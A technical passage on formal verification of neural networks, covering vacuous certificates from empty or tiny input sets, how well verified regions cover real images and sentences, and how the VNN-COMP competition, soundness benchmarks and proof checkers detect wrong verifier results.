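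Nobody is likely to specify such a narrow interval on purpose, but when inputs are coarser, a wider interval can also contain no possible input. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are multiples of 1/255. The interval from 0.499 to 0.501 falls between 127/255 (about 0.498) and 128/255 (about 0.502), so no such file can contain a value in it.

The type rules of VNN-LIB 2.0 do not catch any of these mistakes, because they check number types and array shapes. For example, a query with contradictory bounds is well formed.

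Papers on neural-network verification do not seem to report a published benchmark with an empty input set. This is only weak evidence that the mistake is rare, because users would be more likely to report it in an issue tracker or benchmark repository than in a paper, and a vacuous result looks like any other "verified" result until someone checks the input set.

### Checking for an empty set

The most direct check is to delete the output constraint and solve the rest. For a box, this means comparing each lower limit with its upper limit. For other linear constraints, a linear-programming solver is usually much faster than a verifier, because the problem no longer includes the network. If the query constrains hidden values, the network has to stay in the problem, and the check can be as hard as verification.

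If the solver correctly reports that there is no solution, X is empty. If it returns a point, X is probably non-empty, but the point may satisfy the constraints only within the solver's tolerance. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may accept x ≥ 0.6 together with x ≤ 0.5999999, although no x satisfies both.

A developer can prove that the input set X is not empty by finding an input in the deployed number format that satisfies every input constraint when checked in exact arithmetic. Running that input through the deployed program then shows whether the property holds for it. An input recorded in actual use is best, because it also shows that X includes something the system really receives. Failing to find an input in X by trial and error doesn't prove that X is empty, since X may just be small.

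Another option is to have the verifier try to prove the opposite property, that P is false for every x in X. If a sound verifier proves both properties, X must be empty, because any point in it would both satisfy and violate P. A counterexample to the opposite property is a point in X where P holds, so it is a witness that X is not empty. This check needs no additional software and also works for constraints on hidden values. However, it requires a second verification run, and a timeout or an "unknown" result doesn't establish whether X is empty.

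If an input set is made of alternative branches, all three checks can miss an empty branch. Suppose the specification covers an intruder on the right, between 0.2 and 0.5, or on the left, with the limits swapped as above. Because the right-hand branch contains points, a solver finds a solution, a witness exists and the opposite property fails, even though the certificate covers no inputs on the left. The developer therefore has to check each branch separately, and also each query when a tool has split one specification into many.

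### Vacuity detection in model checking

Model checkers, which test whether all possible behaviours of a hardware or software design satisfy a formula, have the same problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that a formula can pass because the condition it describes never arises, and gave an efficient way to detect this. In 2003, Kupferman and Vardi gave a more general definition, under which a formula holds vacuously if it is true but some part of it does not affect the outcome. Checking for this is now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

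*LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never sends a request satisfies this formula. A tool can check whether a part of a formula matters by replacing it first with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, the part has no effect. Two runs are enough for a part that occurs once. For parts that occur several times, the problem is co-NP-complete in CTL, a common logic for such formulas, so no efficient general method is known.

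The same test applies to the statement "if x is in X, then P(f(x))". The statement always holds if P is replaced with "true", but holds only for an empty X if P is replaced with "false". Testing whether P matters is therefore equivalent to checking whether any input satisfies the constraints that define X.

The test can also show whether the input constraints matter. Replacing "x is in X" with "false" makes the statement trivially true. Replacing it with "true" requires P to hold for every possible input, and if the verifier can still prove the statement, the input constraints are unnecessary. The network may be better than its owner expected, or P may be so weak that no output could violate it, as when P only requires the output of a ReLU to be at least zero.

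A developer can test individual constraints in the same way. In the two-input example from the first section, the property still holds without x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so only x₂ ≥ 0 matters. The certificate could therefore have covered a much larger set, but including the other three constraints was not a mistake.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends vacuity checks to requirements about signals that change over time. One of its examples requires that at some point within 10 seconds, a vehicle's speed either exceeds 100 or exceeds 80 within the next 10 seconds. The first alternative adds nothing, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A tool can detect this only if it takes into account how the two thresholds are related.

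The Certora Prover, a verifier for smart contracts, automates part of this work. Certora's *Vacuity* explains that, by default, the Prover marks a rule as verified if no execution meets the rule's requirements. With the option `rule_sanity`, it reports such a rule as a failure. In the simplest example, a rule requires both x > y and y > x, then asserts "false". Without the option, the Prover marks this rule as verified.

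Another example in the same documentation is harder to spot. The rule requires an amount larger than the user's balance, then calls a function that subtracts the amount from the balance. The requirement can be satisfied, but the subtraction would produce a negative number, which makes the program cancel the transaction. The Prover ignores cancelled transactions by default, so no execution is left and it again verifies "false". Checking only whether the rule's requirements can be satisfied would miss this mistake, just as checking only the input constraints would miss an impossible constraint on a hidden neuron.

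### Sets that contain little more than the reference input

An input set can be non-empty and still be too small to be useful. In the extreme case, it contains a single point. Roy and colleagues illustrate the older version of VNN-LIB with a query that requires each input to be at least 0.0 and at most 0.0. That is harmless in a syntax example, but the same thing can happen by accident. In some programming languages, dividing the integer 8 by the integer 255 gives 0, so an intended ε of 8/255 becomes zero. The resulting certificate covers only the reference image, and running the network once would provide the same information. Printing the width of each interval is enough to catch this error.

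A robustness query with an ordinary ε can also leave out every real input except the one it is centred on. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distance between MNIST images of the same digit as the largest difference in any one pixel. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Two handwritten 1s can look alike but be far apart on this measure, because a slight shift of the pen turns some pixels from black to white.

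A larger ε would not help. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a one together with its nearest training image. The network classifies an altered version of the training image, at a distance of only 0.2, as an eight. The test image is farther away than that, so any set around the training image that is large enough to include the test image also includes a counterexample. Geng and colleagues report that sets around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

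A Lipschitz-based certifier is fast enough that a deployed system could use it to certify the region around each new image instead of relying on regions around old ones. The certificate would then always cover the current input. It would show that small changes to the image cannot alter the predicted class, but not that the class is correct.

Geng and colleagues propose a different kind of input set, based on which neurons an input activates. For each digit, they find the neurons that are active in at least 99% of the training images, and those that are inactive in at least 99%. The new set contains every input that produces this pattern. For the digit one, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every such input correctly, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of ones produce the pattern. The threshold of 99% matters a great deal:

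| Share of training images that must agree on a neuron's state | Test images of ones that match the pattern |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 (99%) |
| 99% | 959 (84%) |
| 95% | 456 (40%) |
| 90% | 126 (11%) |

Lowering the threshold adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. At a threshold of 100%, the pattern matches nearly all images of the digit 1, but verification fails because the pattern also matches inputs that the network misclassifies.

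*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which develops this approach further, calls small regions around data points "extremely overfitted" specifications. However, a pattern taken from the network's own neurons is not an independent definition of what the digit one looks like. It can include meaningless images that happen to activate the same neurons, and it changes whenever the weights change.

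Geng and colleagues also combined the pattern with an ordinary distance limit. They took seven images with known counterexamples and, using the 99% pattern, verified six at ε = 0.3. The network still misclassifies the known counterexamples, but they do not match the pattern and so fall outside the verified set. Some images of a digit do not match its pattern, so a combined set may not contain even its own reference image and needs a separate check for emptiness.

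### Restricting a proof to realistic inputs

An input set can also be so large that a violation at an unrealistic input prevents certification. For example, if an image classifier is verified over all possible combinations of pixel values, most of the inputs are noise.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model to restrict the input set X to the most typical inputs, meaning those whose probability density is above some threshold. A flow model is a neural network that turns random points from a simple distribution into realistic data and can also run in reverse. In general, the set of most typical inputs has a complicated shape that a verifier cannot handle. VeriFlow's flow model stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, so the points with the highest density before the transformation still have the highest density after it. With a suitable starting distribution,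 the most typical inputs therefore come from a simple region around zero, which linear constraints can describe. The verifier then analyses the flow model and the classifier as one network over that region.

The researchers tested this on MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The property required the classifier to be confident whenever it recognised a particular digit. Without the flow model, the verifier's counterexamples were meaningless noise. When the researchers limited X to the most typical 1% of images, the counterexamples looked like sevens and eights, which makes them more useful to a developer fixing the classifier.

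The method is better suited to finding relevant failures than to certifying a system. A set with a probability of 1% covers about one input in a hundred, even if the flow model matches the real data perfectly. If the model has learned the distribution badly, the set is wrong, and no verifier can detect the error. In the speed tests, the proofs covered only part of the 1% set, because its shape did not suit one of the tools. Marabou reached its 200-second time limit on one region that ERAN, a faster but less precise verifier, proved in 20 milliseconds.

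### Text regions that contain few sentences

For text, the input set is a region of sentence vectors, as in the safeNLP benchmark, and most points in it may not correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how many real sentences a verified region contains. They used two small classifiers, one that recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?" and one that recognises medical questions. They represented each sentence as a vector of 30 numbers.

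They drew boxes around the training sentences and counted how many reworded sentences fell inside. A program had produced the reworded sentences by introducing typing errors, changing words or, for the medical questions, rephrasing whole sentences. It produced 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones. The table shows the percentage of boxes that ERAN verified and the percentage of reworded sentences that fell inside at least one box.

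| Boxes | Robot: verified | Robot: sentences inside | Medical: verified | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| ε = 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Around each sentence and some of its rewordings | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |
| One large box per dataset | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |

ERAN verified 97.86% of the smallest boxes, but the medical boxes contained only 10 of the 11,209 reworded sentences, so reporting only that percentage would be very misleading. Making ε ten times larger multiplies the volume of a 30-dimensional box by 10³⁰, and ERAN then verifies almost none of the boxes.

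For the robot questions, boxes shaped by actual rewordings have a similar volume to the ε = 0.05 boxes, but they contain more sentences and are easier to verify. Using the more precise verifier Marabou and training designed for such boxes raised the share of boxes verified to 45.12% for the robot questions and 82.24% for the medical ones.

The coverage figures are still optimistic. They count sentences in every box, including boxes the verifier could not verify, so certificates probably cover a smaller share of the sentences. The test sentences were also made with the same kinds of changes as the boxes, and real users may phrase their questions less predictably.

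A box that contains more sentences can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the other party was human, and one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about being a robot. If its vector lies in a verified box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as a question about being a robot.

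### Whether a worst-case guarantee should follow the data

One objection to these coverage figures is that a worst-case guarantee is not meant to reflect how often inputs occur. An attacker chooses inputs because they are unusual, so a small region around an image can be the right set to verify, even if it contains no other photograph. For a collision-avoidance system, a rare encounter may matter more than thousands of common ones.

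Cordeiro and colleagues argue that, in normal operation, a network should never meet inputs unlike its data, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on them. But they also describe properties that must hold for any input, such as robustness everywhere in the input space. Abu Zaid and colleagues used their flow model to study both typical and unusual inputs. In a second experiment, they searched the unusual images at the edge of the distribution and found some that the classifier labelled with too much confidence.

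The objection is convincing when an attacker or an unusual situation can produce the inputs in X. Someone who can alter a few pixels can produce any representable image in a small region around a photograph, and a certificate for that region rules out this attack. The certificate does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign, which may change some pixels by far more than ε allows.

The objection is much weaker for the smallest text boxes. An attacker can usually send a chatbot only text, not an arbitrary vector. If a box contains the vector of just one sentence, an attacker limited to text can reach only that point in it, and the certificate provides little more protection than a test of that sentence. Whether an input set is suitable therefore depends on who or what can supply the inputs, and a typical dataset covers only ordinary use.

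### Certifiers that certify nothing

Researchers also call a certifier "vacuous" if it never gives a positive answer, as with Murray's method in float16 and ERAN on the largest text boxes. Such a certifier is sound but useless for the inputs in question. A "vacuous bound" is one too loose to be informative, such as an error bound larger than the quantity it applies to.

These failures are easy to notice because the user doesn't get the certificate they asked for. A vacuous result is more dangerous because it comes with a certificate. A tighter analysis or a network trained for verification may help a certifier that certifies nothing, but neither can fix an empty input set, because the proof would still cover no inputs.

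## What competitions, benchmark tests and proof checkers detect

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input supplied with it. A "verified" answer comes with no such input, and a thousand runs without a violation don't show that the answer is correct, because violations may be rare.

Researchers compare verifiers with one another, test them on networks with known violations, check their intermediate results against sample runs, and require them to produce proofs that a separate program can check. These checks mainly test whether the verifier is right about the real-number model of the network.

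### How the annual competition scores a certificate

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs many verifiers on the same queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools and 3,618 queries. A tool earns 10 points for correctly answering that a property holds or is violated, gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer.

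The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the "verified" answer is wrong. If no tool supplies a valid one, the "verified" answer earns points whether or not it is true.

Suppose a tool cannot decide a query and guesses "verified". If p is the probability that another tool refutes the guess, the expected score is

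10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p

Guessing therefore gains points on average whenever p is below 1/16, or about 6%. The expected penalty depends on the chance that another tool refutes the answer. That chance can be close to zero even for a false answer if counterexamples are hard to find.

One entry, SobolBox, earned many points without proving anything. It runs the network on well-spread sample points and uses optimisation to search for more extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it answers "verified". The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it earned points for 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu. Most of the answers are probably true, because other tools proved nearly all the same properties. SobolBox received only two penalties, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks, where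 they made its score negative.

### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is valid if its input lies in the input set and the network's output violates the property. Rounding makes both conditions harder to check, so earlier competitions accepted points that missed a constraint by less than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance can change the answer. Suppose x must be at most 1 and the network violates the property only when x is above 1.00001. The query has no counterexample, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.00005 counts as one. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers could be accepted under the rules.

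Since 2026 the input submitted as a counterexample has to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it in ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and compare the output with the property. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample can be used to penalise tools that answered "verified". If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against other tools. Two tools that give contradictory answers to a borderline query can therefore both earn full points.

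The VNN-COMP 2024 organisers ignore the outputs that tools report with their counterexamples, because some tools omitted them or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

Replay checks a floating-point execution, but most verifiers analyse the real-number model. If rounding alone creates a violation in ONNX Runtime, a verifier can lose points for an answer that is correct over the real numbers. Rounding can also hide a real-number violation, so a verifier may not be penalised for missing it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts on points extremely close to the boundary depend on such details. They fix the software versions, but replay runs on the machine each team chose, and Schlögl and colleagues found that the same model and input can give different outputs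 on different processors.

Replaying a counterexample also uses the ONNX file. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers analyse this translation of the network rather than the original. A developer who deploys the network in another form should therefore replay the counterexample in that form too.

### Incorrect results in 2026

The next table covers the competition's main track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for.

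| Tool | "Verified" answers credited | Violations credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
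| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The penalties cover both false certificates and violations reported without a valid counterexample, so their total is not a count of false certificates. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Since Agate received no credit for any violation, most of its 955 penalties were probably for correct reports of violations with invalid counterexamples.

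On the text benchmark safeNLP, NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties and nnenum received 54 of its 58. This suggests that each tool had one recurring fault, but the totals do not show whether the fault was in its proofs or its counterexamples.

A tool with no penalties may still have issued false certificates. Vibecheck came second overall without a penalty, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. The lack of penalties is good evidence that Vibecheck rarely makes mistakes that other verifiers can expose, but weaker evidence that its answers are correct when nobody can find a counterexample.

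The benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, consists largely of such queries. Its designers removed almost every image for which an attack found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues include the designers' warning that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026 ACT answered "verified" on all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and no other tool on more than 111. ACT may be better at these networks, but if some of its answers were false, the competition would probably not have detected the errors.

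In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team helped discover that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on this benchmark. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou passed the problem to the solver Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where the researchers expected counterexamples. Marabou's developers were still working on the error when the report by Brix and colleagues appeared.

A competition record also applies only to the version and settings that competed. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for other purposes. PyRAT's developers claim that its analysis is sound for floating-point arithmetic when run on a CPU, but its 2026 entry ran on a machine with a GPU.

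### Why agreement between verifiers is weak evidence

Five "verified" results from five verifiers may not be independent confirmations, because verifiers often share methods and code. SuperSimple uses the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, and n2v is a new version of NNV from the same university. Several tools also call Gurobi. Zombori and colleagues found that MIPVerify gave the same wrong answers even with three different solvers.

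Most verifiers also assume that the network computes with real numbers, so they can all miss the same rounding error in the deployed program. This happened with Szász and colleagues' precision-based classifier.

A mistake in a query file affects every verifier that reads it. If the file specifies an empty input set, adding more verifiers doesn't expose the mistake, since they would all correctly answer a query that doesn't test the intended property.

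Agreement between tools is better evidence against mistakes they do not share, such as a programming error in one of them. A mixed-integer solver and a bound-propagation tool with separate code are unlikely to contain the same bug. Separate parsers, which read the query files, can also expose an ambiguous file. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers in several programming languages, which should prevent accidental disagreements, but a bug in one of them could affect every tool that uses it.

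### Networks with known answers

Test designers can avoid relying on other verifiers by building networks for which they already know the answer. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this with logical formulas, much as Manino and colleagues did for some of their C programs. It contains 50 satisfiable formulas, which some assignment of true and false values makes true, and 50 unsatisfiable ones. A network encodes each formula so that the query has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

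Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One way to encode the condition "x₁ or x₂" is with the neuron

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

which is 1 if both variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. The network has one such neuron for each condition and subtracts their sum from 1 to get its first output, y₁. With true/false inputs, y₁ ≥ 1 means that every condition holds.

Fractional inputs could pass the test even when no true/false assignment does. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the neuron is 0, and so are the neurons for the other three conditions formed by negating x₁, x₂ or both. No true/false assignment satisfies all four. The network therefore needs a second output, y₂, which can be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is positive except at 0 and 1, where it is zero, so also requiring y₂ ≤ 0 rules out fractional inputs.

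α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly in 2026. CORA answered 99 correctly and received one penalty. Its mistake must have been on a satisfiable formula, because it received credit for all 50 unsatisfiable ones. SuperSimple received 14 penalties.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) instead plants counterexamples in trained networks. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so an easily found counterexample would test only the attack. Each network is therefore trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs but classify most others correctly and robustly, so that an attack has little to guide it towards the chosen ones. The benchmark has 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, which include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with three types of activation function. The counterexamples can be kept secret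 from verifier developers, who then cannot tune their tools to find them.

The 2026 competition used a smaller set of 60 queries on two networks. Only some of the queries have planted counterexamples.

| Tool | "Verified" answers credited | Violations credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
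| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and still received a penalty on it. CORA found none of the violations but received no penalty. This is the result to expect from a sound verifier that leaves hard problems unsolved.

Teams choose which benchmarks to enter, and ACT, nnenum and SobolBox did not enter this one. The scoring also does not yet make full use of known answers. Under the disagreement rule, a tool receives no penalty for a false "verified" answer if no tool finds the planted counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list judging each tool against the known answers as an idea for future competitions.

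A tool that passes these tests may still fail on other networks. The two competition networks use only common operations such as convolution and ReLU, so testing on them cannot reveal a mistake in how a verifier handles other operations, such as sigmoid.

### Comparing bounds with sample runs

The intermediate results behind a "verified" answer can be tested on individual inputs, although the answer itself can't be confirmed by replaying a single input. A bound-propagation tool computes a range for every neuron. If any input in the set gives a value outside one of these ranges, the analysis contains an error. ACT checks for such errors by comparing sample runs of the network with the computed bounds.

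In the two-input network from the first section, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a bug makes a verifier ignore x₂ and compute a range from 0 to 1 for h₁. No counterexample can expose the bug, because the property holds on the whole square. But the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives h₁ = 2, which lies outside the computed range.

If the sample runs use the deployed program, they can also expose large rounding errors or changed weights. Any sample that satisfies the input constraints shows that the input set is not empty. But the check can miss an error that affects only a few inputs, and a range that is too narrow by one rounding step will rarely fail it.

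### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that no counterexample exists, which a checker then confirms step by step without repeating the search. For the two-input network, a counterexample must satisfy a ≤ b for some x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. A proof can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, which determines whether h₂ is zero, then multiply the constraints by suitable weights and add them so that the variables cancel.

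| Case | What a ≤ b means | Constraints to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | −2x₂ − 0.75 ≥ 0 | 2 times x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.75 ≥ 0 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ − 0.75 ≥ 0 | x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.75 ≥ 0 |

Both sums are impossible, so there is no counterexample. The proof consists of the split and the weights. The checker must confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each ReLU has the right formula in each case, and that the sums are correct. Here h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ in both cases because neither input is negative.

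Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, using a method that Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz published in 2022. A proof is a tree of case splits with a set of weights for each final case. It also includes justifications for bounds that the verifier derived from ReLUs. Finding the splits and weights can take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. The proof can still be very large if there are many cases.

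The verifier may compute the weights in floating point, so they may be slightly wrong. With a weight of 1.999 instead of 2, the first sum becomes −0.001x₂ − 0.75 ≥ 0. The checker can still accept the contradiction by computing the largest possible value of the left side, which is −0.75 because x₂ is at least 0. The same test would reject 10⁻⁹z ≥ 1 from the earlier example, which a solver's tolerance can turn into a false contradiction.

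A checker that rounds could make the same mistake. Researchers have therefore written a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and researchers can use the theorem prover to prove properties of its code.

VNN-COMP does not require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. Under such a rule, answers without proofs, like SobolBox's, would earn no credit, and the score for a "verified" answer would no longer depend on whether another tool can find a counterexample.

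The checker still needs the right constraints. Roy and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB 1.0 never defined which mathematical problem a query represents, which makes checkable proofs harder to develop. They give version 2.0 such a definition and formalise it in Agda, a theorem prover. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so someone has to decide what each operator in the network file computes. If the verifier and the checker share a wrong translation, the checker will accept a proof about the wrong function.

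### Valid proofs about the wrong inputs or weights

Suppose an engineer swaps the bounds on x₁ in the example, so that the query requires x₁ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ 0. Adding x₁ ≥ 1 and −x₁ ≥ 0 gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. A checker will accept this proof, even in exact arithmetic, although the certificate is vacuous because no input satisfies both bounds.

The proof never uses the constraint a ≤ b or anything about the network, which is a clue that the input set may be empty. A checker could warn the user whenever a proof gives the output constraints zero weight in every case. The absence of a warning would not show that the input set contains a point, since a solver may use the output constraints even when it does not need them. A more reliable test is to find a witness, an input that satisfies the input constraints.

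Suppose the bounds are correct, but someone has retrained the network since the proof and doubled the weight on h₂. The old proof remains valid for the old file. If the checker reads the new file, a ≤ b becomes x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.75 ≥ 0 in the first case. Adding 2 times x₂ ≥ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ − 0.75 ≥ 0, which holds, for example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The checker therefore rejects the proof.

Rechecking a proof against the deployed file can detect a harmful change in the weights. Unlike comparing hashes, it need not raise a false alarm after a harmless re-export. But if the checker reads the network's constraints from the proof or an archived copy, it will accept the old proof even though the weights have changed. Roy and colleagues add that users should also record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which users sometimes omit.

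The following table shows which premises each check can test. None of the checks covers preprocessing that the ONNX file leaves out. The last column shows only whether a check can detect an empty input set, because no check can establish whether the set contains the inputs that matter.

| Check | Verifier is right about the model | Deployed arithmetic | Preprocessing | Deployed weights | Input set is not empty |
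|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying another tool's counterexample | If a tool finds one | Only in the runtime used | No | Only if replayed on the deployed network | If a tool finds one |
| Agreement between verifiers | Only for errors they do not share | No | No | No | No |
| Networks with known answers | Only on the test networks | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing bounds with sample runs | Only on the samples | If the deployed program runs the samples | No | If the deployed program runs the samples | If a sample meets the constraints |
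| Checking a proof in exact arithmetic | Yes, if the constraints are right | No | No | If the checker reads the deployed file | No, but the proof may contain a clue |
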